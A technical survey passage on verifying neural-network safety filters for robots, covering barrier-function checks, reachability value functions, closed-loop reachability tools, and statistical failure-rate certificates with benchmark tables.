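A simple rule is to cut the longest edge. Li and colleagues often prefer to cut the variable that most influences the bound, although this does not always help. They measure influence by multiplying the variable's coefficient in the final linear function by the width of the box in that direction. Vertovec and colleagues use triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes, because the barrier condition ties several variables together, which makes cuts parallel to the axes inefficient. In their tests, regions where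 B or the left side of the inequality was close to zero needed the most splitting.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of the splits. When a linear bound fails to prove the condition for a whole box, it may still prove it for part of the box, and the verifier can clip that part away. In the example, the first pass over the box from −0.25 to 0.75 produces the line 0.25 − 0.5x, which is positive for every x below 0.5, so the condition is already proved for those states. Only the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75 remains, where the slope is exactly −1 and the next bound is 0.875, so the verifier never has to split at zero. On some benchmarks this clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN.

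### What can go wrong at a kink

The function B(x) = 1 − |x| has no gradient at 0, and the hand proof split the box there, using a different slope on each side. The missing gradient is harmless here because the state can leave the safe set only through the edge, where B = 0, and the kink is at the centre, where B = 1.

A kink on the edge is another matter. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables:

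ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The safe set is a diamond, and u has no limits. Wherever B has a gradient, some control satisfies the condition, yet the diamond is not invariant because the state can leave through its top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The condition requires u to be about −5 or lower just to the right of the corner and about 5 or higher just to the left. These controls push the state back and forth across the line x₁ = 0, while x₂, which u does not affect directly, grows at a rate of about 5 until the state leaves the diamond. This happens to every trajectory that starts in the diamond with x₂ above 0.2.

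Suppose a verifier splits at x₁ = 0 and uses the one-sided slope in each half. With actuator limits such as ±10, the verifier would pass both halves near the corner and approve a false barrier. Random testing would almost never sample the points with no gradient either, because they have zero volume.

Designers can either use a smooth network, as Vertovec and colleagues did with tanh in all their tests, or keep the ReLUs and check the kinks explicitly.

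Zhang and colleagues take the second route. Their program divides the state space into small cubes and uses bound propagation to discard every cube that the edge of the safe set cannot cross. In the remaining cubes, it lists the linear pieces of the network that could meet the edge, then uses linear programming to remove those that do not. For each piece left, it uses optimisation to look for a state where no allowed control works. It repeats this search wherever pieces meet, where the control must also keep the state on the piece whose slope it relies on. No control can do this at the top of the diamond, so the check finds the fault.

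They call the method exact because its conditions are both necessary and sufficient, so a valid barrier cannot fail the check because of a loose bound. In practice, exactness depends on solving the final optimisation problems globally. If the dynamics are nonlinear, a solver that finds only local optima could miss a violation.

### SMT solvers, exact enumeration or bound propagation

Many earlier projects instead used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. The designer enters the negation of the desired property, a formula stating that the inequality fails at some state with B ≥ 0. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the barrier is valid. dReal is popular for this because it accepts sines and exponentials, up to a numerical tolerance that the user sets.

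Checking the condition with dReal takes little preparation, but it is slow. Wei and colleagues point out that dReal works only with ranges of values, does not use gradients, and runs only on CPUs. Their own branch-and-bound program uses bounds on second and third derivatives and runs on GPUs.

Vertovec and colleagues compared dReal with their own verifier on the same trained networks. Four of the six problems they used have two state variables, one has three (a drone avoiding an obstacle), and one has four (a cart balancing a pole).

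| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

On a desktop computer with a modest 6 GB graphics card, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two problems that dReal solved. The last row, which lists three million regions and 36 minutes, is presumably for the cart and pole.

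The table also shows that network size and state dimension increase verification time in different ways. The larger network reduced the speed to about 60 regions a second, compared with 600 to 1,400 for the others. An extra state variable multiplies the number of regions. Three million regions over four variables is roughly 42 along each axis. At that density, the seven physical variables of Hu's car and pedestrian would need about 200 billion regions, which would take five years at the speed of the last test. This is a crude estimate, and newer hardware and clipping would both reduce it, but every further variable would multiply the time by about 42. A complete proof of this kind therefore suits robots whose motion can be described with a few variables, or a simplified model of a more complex robot.

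Exact enumeration shows the same pattern. For a two-variable problem and a single layer of 64 ReLUs, Zhang and colleagues' exact method took 2 seconds, while the SMT solvers dReal and Z3 had not finished after three hours. With two layers of 512 units, the exact method took about 10 minutes. But it took 3.3 hours on a three-variable drone problem with two layers of only 64 units, and 3.9 hours on a six-variable spacecraft problem with layers of 32 units. Most of that time was spent listing linear pieces, and the spacecraft network had over 207,000 to check. An eight-variable problem with one layer of 16 units took 35 seconds.

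Because the tests used different networks and computers, the times in the next table are only a rough guide.

| Method | Networks | Among the hardest cases solved | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solving with dReal | Most activation functions | Two layers of 64 tanh units, 30 minutes | Very small networks, or a second check on another tool's proof |
| Exact enumeration | ReLU only | Six variables, layers of 32 units, 3.9 hours | ReLU barriers, especially with kinks on the edge of the safe set |
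| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Most activation functions | Four variables, two layers of 64 tanh units, 36 minutes | Smooth networks, wide networks and most other cases |

If the designer has not yet trained the network, a smooth network verified with bound propagation is the better default. Smooth networks have no kinks, and Vertovec and colleagues found that tanh consistently gave the largest invariant sets. On one standard benchmark, their large tanh network produced a larger set than the ReLU network of Zhang and colleagues.

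Whichever method they choose, designers must also decide whether to verify the barrier alone or with a particular controller. Zhang and colleagues used dReal to test a drone barrier with the drone's normal controller, and it failed. At the counterexample, B was 0.0033 and the controller was driving it down at a rate of 1.30. The barrier was not at fault, since B would have risen slightly with no control at all. A filter that enforces the barrier condition is meant to correct the controller in this situation, so the right property to prove for such a filter is that some allowed control satisfies that condition.

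### Newer verifiers and the annual competition

General-purpose verifiers compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The organisers run every tool on standard cloud hardware, with networks and properties in common file formats, and the tools' authors supply the settings. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, and LeCates and Wu list it and NeuralSAT as the top two tools in the two competitions before their paper.

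A high rank is good evidence that a tool is fast and well maintained, but weaker evidence that it can verify a barrier. Most of the benchmarks concern other things, such as image classifiers. One of the eleven benchmark sets from 2025 that LeCates and Wu used covers neural certificates for control systems. It has twelve instances, each with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

On those twelve, their own tool, Luna, computed slightly tighter bounds than the library behind α,β-CROWN and took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.8. Luna is written in C++, so engineers can build it into other verification software more easily than the Python original. It does not yet support tanh, sine or the multiplication of two varying quantities, so it can bound a ReLU network's output but not the product of a gradient and a robot's dynamics. Designers should therefore check which operations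 a tool supports before they consider its ranking. Like other leading verifiers, Luna computes with rounded numbers, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The first attempt at training rarely produces a barrier that passes verification. In an early approach, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trained a controller and a barrier together on a grid of sampled states until neither violated any condition on the grid, and only then checked the pair with an SMT solver. For a simple car following a path, the grid had 65,536 points, and the networks had only 5 hidden units in the controller and 10 in the barrier.

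Counterexample-guided training adds any violation the solver finds to the training data, retrains the network, and repeats until the verifier finds none. This focuses training on the places where the network is wrong. But Li and colleagues note that it typically needs a carefully designed starting point, and that the resulting network may be hard to verify even if it is correct. Each counterexample is a single state, and correcting the network there does not tighten the bounds over the surrounding box.

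They favour certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds directly. The program divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed lower bound for each, and penalises the network by the amount the bound falls below zero, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable in the network's weights. As training proceeds, the program splits boxes whose bounds stay negative, and it can also add counterexamples. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

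Both kinds of training, like ordinary training, can produce a useless barrier that meets the condition but has almost no safe states. The property to prove is "B(x) < 0, or the inequality holds", so training can remove a counterexample either by changing the slope of B so that the inequality holds or by lowering B until the state is no longer in the safe set. Lowering B is often easier, so the safe set may shrink to almost nothing after many rounds.

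The weak actuator in the example shows how this happens. With |u| ≤ 0.4 and barriers of the form B = c − |x|, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 − 0.5c at the edge of the set, so every c up to 0.8 gives a valid barrier. The best choice is 0.8, but the margin at the edge is then exactly zero, and a verifier that needs a strictly positive bound will keep splitting until it runs out of time. At c = 0.7 the margin is 0.05. At c = 0.1 it is 0.35, which makes the proof quick, but the set is too small for the filter to be useful. Some shrinking is therefore reasonable to get a proof that finishes, but the barrier condition doesn't limit how much.

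The percentage of the state space certified is a common measure of success, but it does not show whether the network marks any states as safe. Vertovec and colleagues report that they certified 100% of the state space in all six problems, meaning that every state satisfied the property. A network that returns −1 everywhere would also score 100%. To guard against this in training, they use the usual reward for marking sampled states as safe, and they introduce the invariance condition only after the network has learned to tell safe regions from unsafe ones. Readers still need the volume of the safe set as well as the percentage to judge a result of this kind.

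A stronger safeguard is to specify a region that the safe set must contain and verify that too. Zhao and colleagues define a barrier so that its safe set must include a given set of starting states. This gives the verifier one more property to check, B(x) ≥ 0 throughout the region, which is easy because it involves no gradients. In the example, requiring the safe set to contain everything from −0.5 to 0.5 would rule out the useless barriers and still allow a good margin. But if the designers required −0.9 to 0.9, no barrier could satisfy the requirement, and retraining would continue indefinitely, with a new counterexample each time and no sign that the requirement was impossible.

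## Checking reachability value functions and closed-loop motion

Many learned filters use a safety value function instead of a barrier function, and the networks that represent value functions have to meet different conditions. Designers may also want to know where the filtered robot can go in the next few seconds. An invariance proof does not show this, so a verifier has to follow the motion step by step.

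### An inequality in place of the equation

Training always leaves some error, so a verifier that tested a trained network against the exact fixed-point equation for V would reject it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, call exact verification almost impossible for this reason. Proving that the equation holds at almost every state would not be enough either. Jang and Xiao show that a function can satisfy the continuous-time equation almost everywhere and still overestimate the true value, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

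For safety, an inequality is enough. With g as the present margin, x′ as the next state and no disturbances, it is:

V(x) ≤ min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

Suppose a network satisfies this everywhere and returns 0.5 at the current state. The current margin is then at least 0.5, and some control leads to a state with a value of at least 0.5, where the same argument applies. The robot can therefore keep its margin at 0.5 or more forever, so the true value is also at least 0.5. The same reasoning holds for any value the network returns, so a network that satisfies the condition everywhere never overestimates the true value.

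In the corridor, the true value is d − s²/4. If training produced d − s²/3 instead, the network would pass, because this quantity never exceeds the gap and never falls under full braking. It is wrong by 0.75 m at 3 m/s, but this only makes the filter require a gap of 3 m instead of 2.25 m. If training produced d − s²/5, the filter would allow a gap of 1.8 m at that speed. After 0.1 s of full braking from there, the gap is 1.51 m and the speed is 2.8 m/s, so the value has dropped from zero to about −0.06. This drop gives the verifier a counterexample. A network that adds a constant 10 cm to the true value also fails. Its value does not fall under full braking, but it exceeds g, so the network marks a stationary robot 5 cm inside the failure set as safe.

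Yang and colleagues verify a weaker version that concerns only the sign of V. For a fixed fallback policy, they prove that every state with V ≥ 0 has a non-negative margin, and that the fallback leads from there to another state with V ≥ 0. These states therefore form a safe set for that fallback, though possibly not the largest one. The proof doesn't guarantee that the exact values of V inside the set are correct.

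This check can reject a set in which every state is safe. At speeds up to 3 m/s, the robot can stop in time from any gap of 3 m or more. But if it is still moving when the gap is exactly 3 m, the gap will shrink below 3 m even under full braking, so the set is not invariant. The verifier then reports a counterexample, even though the robot would stop before hitting anyone.

Comparing V at successive time steps requires no gradients, so the kinks in a ReLU network cause no problems here. But the proof covers only the moments when the filter acts. At 3 m/s and ten checks a second, the robot travels 30 cm between checks, and designers have to account for that motion separately.

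Reinforcement learning makes verification even more necessary. It usually trains on a discounted equation, V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), V(x′)}, with γ slightly below one so that repeated updates converge from any starting point. If γ = 0.9 and a robot with a margin of 30 cm will be 2 cm inside an obstacle one step later and stay there, its discounted value is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 cm. This value is positive, so even a perfectly trained network would mark the unsafe state as safe.

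Yang and colleagues look for counterexamples using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable equal to 0 or 1 represents each ReLU that could be active or inactive, and linear constraints describe the rest of the network. If the solver shows that no state has V(x) ≥ 0 and V(x′) < 0, the set is invariant. The method needs piecewise linear dynamics, so for robots with other dynamics they train a ReLU network to approximate the motion, and the proof applies to that approximation. They obtained verified networks for all nine of their tasks, which have two to six state variables, but a relatively small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours to verify.

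They also found a way to limit how much the safe set shrinks during retraining. If a state violates no constraint and the fallback leads from it into the safe set in one step, adding that state keeps the set invariant. Their training program searches for such states and adjusts the network toward including them.

### Verifying an action-value function

A filter that uses V has to predict the next state x′ before it can approve an action. A filter that uses an action-value function Q(x, u) can approve one without that prediction, by evaluating the network once for the value of taking action u in state x and acting as safely as possible afterwards. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) verifies such functions with two conditions. Whenever Q(x, u) ≥ 0, the margin g(x) must be non-negative, and some next action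 u′ must give Q(x′, u′) ≥ 0.

Searching for the best u′ inside the solver would take a lot of computation, so a second trained network proposes one. If the proposed action passes the check, a suitable action exists and the proof is sound. A poor proposal can only make a valid Q-function fail.

The Q-network's architecture also matters. For the corridor robot, a short time step Δt changes V by about Δt(−s + su/2), which contains the product of speed and braking. An ordinary ReLU network that takes s and u as inputs has difficulty representing products. The multiplicative Q-network has one branch for the state and another for the state and action together. Each branch outputs eight numbers, and the network multiplies the two sets in pairs and adds up the results. Because this multiplication is built in, two hidden layers of 32 units per branch are enough, so the solver has few ReLUs to handle.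 Both branches are piecewise linear, so the check is the same as before except for some quadratic constraints, which the commercial solver Gurobi accepts.

The table gives the size of the safe set, apparently as a fraction of all state-action pairs, after retraining on counterexamples and after the final proof. The double integrator is a point that accelerates along a line, or in a plane in the 2D version. The unicycle is a simple wheeled robot. Each system has three to six variables, counting both state and action.

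| System | Ordinary network, retrained | Ordinary network, verified | Multiplicative network, retrained | Multiplicative network, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| 2D double integrator | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

The ordinary network ended with an empty safe set in every case. The multiplicative network's safe set shrank by between 10% and 33% from retraining to proof, and for the double integrator the verified set is still smaller than the true one. Li, Hu and colleagues name the processors they used but give no running times, so it is hard to judge how far the quadratic check would scale. They call the filter model-free because it needs no model of the robot while it runs, but the proof does need one because its second condition contains the next state.

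### Retraining on regions instead of single states

Clement and colleagues look for whole regions of states that the network wrongly marks as safe, rather than single counterexamples. Their program samples states, labels each one by whether it violates either of Yang and colleagues' conditions, and fits randomised decision trees to the labels. Each tree cuts the state space into boxes. Together, the boxes that the trees agree on should cover at least a chosen fraction of the violating volume, such as 95%, with a stated confidence.

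The program then draws states from those boxes, checks each one exactly, and retrains the network on the real violations. It rebuilds the boxes periodically as the network changes. After enough rounds without a violation, a MILP solver attempts the proof, and the program adds any counterexample to the training data.

Clement and colleagues compared this with the gradient-based search that Yang and colleagues use. They measured the share of safe states in the certified set, counting a state as safe if the fallback broke no constraint in 100 simulated steps from that state. All the networks in the table had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and the figures are averages over three random initialisations.

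| Task | State variables | Share certified, gradient search | Share certified, regions | Total time, gradient search | Total time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

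Retraining takes up most of this time, as the final proofs took between 3 and 70 seconds with the new method. The gain is clearest for the racing car, which the older search never certified, and for the robot arm. However, the arm's time under the older search had a standard deviation above 10,000 seconds across initialisations, so the exact speed-up is unreliable. Regions did not enlarge the certified set for the cart and pole, where the violating states have curved boundaries that boxes fit badly. For the arm, plain random sampling led to no proof after 5,000 training iterations, while using regions led to one after about 2,100.

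They then tested the racing car's filter in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, with randomly placed obstacles and a steering delay of 0.11 s. Over five runs, the task policy alone collided every time and the fallback alone collided four times. With the filter, the car never collided, and the filter intervened in 58% of the steps on average. The same network also ran on a one-tenth-scale physical car, on a track new to it. The car completed one run without obstacles and another with six, with no violations in either.

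The proof accounts for only part of this success. The verified model treats the free width on either side of the car as constant, so an obstacle that narrows the track can immediately put the car outside the certified set. The software then brakes, which the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes that the verified model of the car under its fallback is exact. Clement and colleagues suggest proving the condition with an extra margin to allow for the model's errors.

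### Which of these guarantees are deterministic

The MILP proof and the quadratic check on Q-functions are deterministic, and their results hold for every state in the box, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. The decision trees' coverage is probabilistic, but the trees only guide training, so the final guarantee does not depend on them. The certified shares in the table are estimates from 100,000 sampled states. The collision counts are only test results, and five runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 45%.

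A theorem in *ConDR* can support either type of guarantee. If the residual exceeds zero by at most δ at every state and time, the learned value is at most δT too high, where T is the time limit. Raising the filter's threshold from 0 to δT then removes every state that the network wrongly marked as safe. For a 13-variable quadrotor and a time limit of one second, *ConDR* estimates δ as 0.158 from 200,000 random samples. With 99.9% confidence, this bound holds for 99% of the sampled distribution, but the theorem requires it to hold everywhere, so the adjusted set is not certified. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses an SMT solver to prove a bound on the residual over the whole domain, which makes the guarantee deterministic.

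### Enclosing the motion step by step

A verifier follows the motion by computing, for each step, a box that contains every state the robot could reach. The box usually also contains states that the robot can never reach.

In a simplified example, a corridor robot can change its speed instantly. Every half second, its controller sets the speed in m/s equal to the gap in metres, so the gap halves at each step. If the gap starts between 2 and 3 m, it is between 1 and 1.5 m after one step.

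A verifier that bounds the gap and the speed separately gets a much wider box. The speed is between 2 and 3 m/s, so the robot covers between 1 and 1.5 m. The smallest gap is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 m and the largest is 3 − 1 = 2 m. The 0.5 m comes from pairing the shortest gap with the speed that belongs to the longest, a combination that never occurs on the robot. By these bounds, the robot covers between 0.25 and 1 m in the next step, so the box stretches from 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 m to 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 m. This box includes a collision, although the real robot is still at least half a metre away.

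| Step | True gap (m) | Gap and speed bounded separately (m) | Linear bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.95 to 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 1.75 | 0.43 to 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.38 | −1.38 to 2 | 0.16 to 0.46 |

The true range halves at each step, while the range computed from separate bounds grows by half. The last column shows the result when the verifier uses linear bound propagation and the speed is known to within 0.1 m/s as a function of the gap. This preserves the link between gap and speed, and the error stays small enough to rule out a collision.

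A switching filter makes the problem worse because its output jumps. Suppose the task policy always commands 2 m/s. Every half second, the filter lets the robot continue if the gap will still be at least 1 m after the next half second, and otherwise stops it at once. The robot therefore advances 1 m if the gap is at least 2 m, and otherwise stays put. From any starting gap between 1.8 and 2.6 m, the gap never falls below 1 m.

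The threshold of 2 m lies inside the starting box, so a verifier that works with the whole box has to allow both outcomes for every state in it. After one step, its box runs from 0.8 to 2.6 m. The threshold is still inside, so after two steps the box runs from −0.2 to 2.6 m, and the proof fails. The verifier can avoid this by splitting the box at the threshold and following each part separately. This works well here because, after one step, the robot stays put from then on in both parts. In general, though, each part may reach the threshold again and need another split. Ten steps can produce 1,024 boxes, and they cover only one second of motion if the filter checks ten times a second.

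When the loop contains an optimisation, the verifier has to bound the solution of a problem that changes with the state. For the corridor robot's smallest-correction filter, that solution is the larger of the braking that the task policy proposes and 2 − 2(d − s²/4)/s. Because this formula divides by the speed, bounds on it become very loose for boxes that include low speeds. With several actuators and safety conditions, a different formula applies for each combination of conditions that restricts the action. The verifier can instead assume that the filter might choose any action the conditions allow, which is sound but makes the boxes grow faster.

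### What current tools can enclose

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for moving systems controlled by neural networks. In the latest edition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues ran four tools on twelve benchmarks (*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Most of the tools describe the reachable states with more flexible shapes than boxes. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the tasks.

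| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller start only |
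| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | no result | smaller start only |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | smaller start only | not proved | no result |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA enclosed the motion of a 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but could handle the four-variable cart and pole only with each variable's starting range cut to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 s for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that so many steps make the enclosures too loose. In the docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Training also affects difficulty. CORA verified the navigating robot's second network, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the first.

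None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, and the tasks test controllers without a separate safety filter. The task closest to a switching filter is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that switches between nine networks depending on its previous advice to the pilot. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for this switching, so their developers wrote special programs. CROWN-Reach avoided branching by proving at each step that only one piece of advice was possible. All three tools fixed the pilot's response in advance instead of covering every response the benchmark allows.

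The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously. It found a violation on a pendulum task that the other three tools verified with a controller acting every 0.05 s. Both results can be right because they concern different control rates.

### When to use each method

An invariance proof is the best choice for a filter that has to work indefinitely with any task policy. The conditions on V depend only on the network and the fallback, so engineers can replace the task policy without repeating the proof. But the verifier has to check the whole safe set, and the complete proofs described here cover systems with at most six state variables.

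An enclosure is computed for a particular controller, so to enclose the whole filtered robot, the verifier has to include the task policy or allow for every action it might propose. It is often more practical to enclose only the fallback manoeuvre, from the edge of the safe set until the robot is at rest. The filter does not switch during the manoeuvre, and tools that model continuous motion also cover the time between control steps. For the corridor robot at 3 m/s and ten control steps a second, the manoeuvre takes 15 steps. The quadrotor result suggests that this approach can work with twelve variables, provided the starting set is small or the verifier can split it into manageable pieces.

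A grid solution helps show how much of the largest safe set the network leaves out, which neither proof does. It contains numerical errors, so it can expose a bad network but does not replace a proof. For a chase between two aircraft, *ConDR* used a grid with 81 points along each of three axes. DeepReach's value was at or below the true value in only 66% of states, compared with 96% for the new method. The same grid also worked for a six-variable version of the chase, because only the aircraft's relative position and heading matter.

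No such reference was available for the paper's problems with nine and thirteen variables. For a ten-variable quadrotor, Jang and Xiao used a substitute, counting a state as safe if at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. This misses safe states that need a more precise manoeuvre, so a network can appear to cover more of the safe set than it does.

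## Bounding the failure rate by simulated runs

Complete proofs so far cover systems with up to about six state variables. For a robot with nine or thirteen, designers can simulate the fallback policy from many random starts and count the failures. Lin and Bansal turn that count into a certified limit on the failure rate. Their method needs only the network's outputs and a simulator, so a larger network or an extra state variable makes each run slower but does not increase the number of runs required.

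### From a count of failures to a certified limit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a level δ. The candidate safe set contains every state whose learned value is at least δ.
2. Draw N starting states independently from this set. Since the set has no formula, the program draws states from the whole space and discards those with lower values.
3. Simulate the fallback policy from each start up to the time limit, and record the smallest safety margin along the way.
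4. Count the k runs that entered the failure set.
5. Find the smallest ε that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the starts in the set lead to failure.

The sum is the probability of seeing at most k failures in N runs when the true failure rate is ε. If the true rate were above the certified limit, the probability of seeing so few failures would be at most β, so the limit is wrong only if the designers happened to draw such a sample.

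If no run fails, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε.

For β = 10⁻¹⁶, ln(1/β) is 36.84. Dividing by ε = 10⁻⁵ gives about 3,684,136 runs, and the exact formula gives 3,684,118, the number Lin and Bansal use.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure rate that can be certified. Going from β = 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ only doubles the number of runs, while dividing ε by ten multiplies it by ten. When some runs fail, the certified limit also depends only weakly on β. In one of Lin and Bansal's sets, 731 of the 3,684,118 runs failed, or 0.0198%. The certified limit is 0.021% at β = 0.1 and about 0.027% at β = 10⁻¹⁶. Designers can therefore make β small enough to ignore.

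*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) describes an earlier version of the method that could certify only sets in which no sampled run failed. Whenever runs failed, the program raised δ to the highest learned value among their starting states and drew a fresh sample. It usually finished within three or four rounds. But one unsafe state with a very high learned value could raise δ so far that most of the safe set disappeared.

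### Why scenario optimisation and conformal prediction agree

Lin and Bansal derive the limit from two theories that developed separately. One, scenario optimisation, comes from control engineering. For optimisation problems with random constraints, it bounds the probability that a solution computed from sampled constraints will violate a new one. Here the solution is a single number, the margin that runs should achieve, and each run supplies one constraint. After the designers discard the k constraints from failed runs, the best solution is the smallest margin among the successful runs. Any new run that fails has a smaller margin than that, so the bound also applies to the probability of failure.

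Split conformal prediction is a method from statistics and machine learning for putting error ranges around a model's predictions. The user gives each example in a held-out calibration set a score for how bad it is, sorts the scores and picks one as a threshold. The theory then describes how often the scores of new examples will exceed it. If the score is the negative of the margin and the threshold is the score of the worst successful run, the result is again the binomial sum.

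They agree because both depend only on how the runs rank. We can assign each sampled run a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of all possible runs that do worse. If there are no ties, these numbers are uniformly distributed for any robot or network. The worst successful run has the (k + 1)th smallest of the N numbers. Its number exceeds ε exactly when at most k of the N numbers fall below ε, and the binomial sum is the probability that this happens.

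Lin and Bansal prove that any split conformal problem reduces to scenario optimisation with discarded constraints. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, connect the two methods in both directions. A follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), interprets the discarded constraints as exceptions already permitted in the conformal argument, but presents this as a new interpretation, not a stronger theorem.

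Papers that report conformal results can quote different guarantees. The most common one limits the average failure rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1), which is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for no failures (k = 0) in N = 3,684,118 runs. That is 37 times smaller than ε = 10⁻⁵, but the two limits aren't directly comparable. The conformal limit averages over all the samples the designers might have drawn, while the binomial limit applies, with a stated confidence, to the set they actually certified.

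### Three vehicles and a rocket

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that move at constant speed and can only steer. The nine state variables are each car's two position coordinates and heading, and a run fails if any two cars come too close. The largest set without a failure in the sample covered 0.56 of the state space, with certified safety of 99.999%. When Lin and Bansal lowered δ and accepted some failures, certified safety fell to 99.974%, but the set grew to 0.81 of the state space.

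Permitting a failure rate 26 times higher made the safe set 45% larger. Most of that gain may be available at a lower rate, since another test on the same problem certified 0.782 of the space at ε = 10⁻⁴. Intermediate rates are therefore worth checking before accepting the largest set.

The second example is a rocket with six state variables that must reach a landing zone. When Lin and Bansal added no-go zones beside the landing zone, they could not certify any set at ε = 10⁻⁴. A level separates safe starting states from unsafe ones only if the network ranks them correctly, and here the network evidently ranked some unsafe ones too high. Raising δ then removes safe states along with the unsafe ones. Hu makes a related criticism of filters that rely on runtime inference, which is that using one level for the whole set shrinks it even where the filter works well.

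Lin and Bansal addressed this by retraining the network on simulated runs. For each sampled start, the network learned to predict the smallest margin the existing fallback policy reached during the run. Errors on the cautious side counted a thousandth as much as errors on the dangerous side.

| Problem | Share certified before retraining | Share certified after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 0.782 | 0.80 |
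| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

All six figures are for ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The retrained network is better at identifying the starting states that the fallback policy can handle, but the policy did not change, so the rocket flies no better. A filter built this way needs the original network to choose actions and the retrained one to check states.

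Better initial training can achieve more. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, give DeepReach approximate answers to learn from. To produce them, their program randomly perturbs a control sequence, simulates the results, keeps the best and repeats. At ε = 10⁻³, the certified share rose from 71% to 94% for a 13-variable quadrotor and from 0% to 76% for a seven-variable racing car. For a simple vertical drone, they certified 24.6% of the space, compared with the 26.2% that is safe according to a grid solution.

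### Failures can cluster

Because ε is an average, the failures it allows can lie close together. In nine dimensions, a box that spans 36% of every variable's range contains 0.01% of the volume. A certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ therefore allows a region almost that large in which every run fails.

Published results suggest that failures do cluster in particular situations. Retraining changed the three-vehicle safe set most where one car was between the other two, and Lin and Bansal suspect that safety there was harder for the original network to model. Jang and Xiao's quadrotor network collided in 0.004% of runs in rooms with few obstacles and in 0.16% of runs in rooms with many, a rate 40 times as high. A certificate averaged over both kinds of room would be of little use to the owner of a crowded warehouse.

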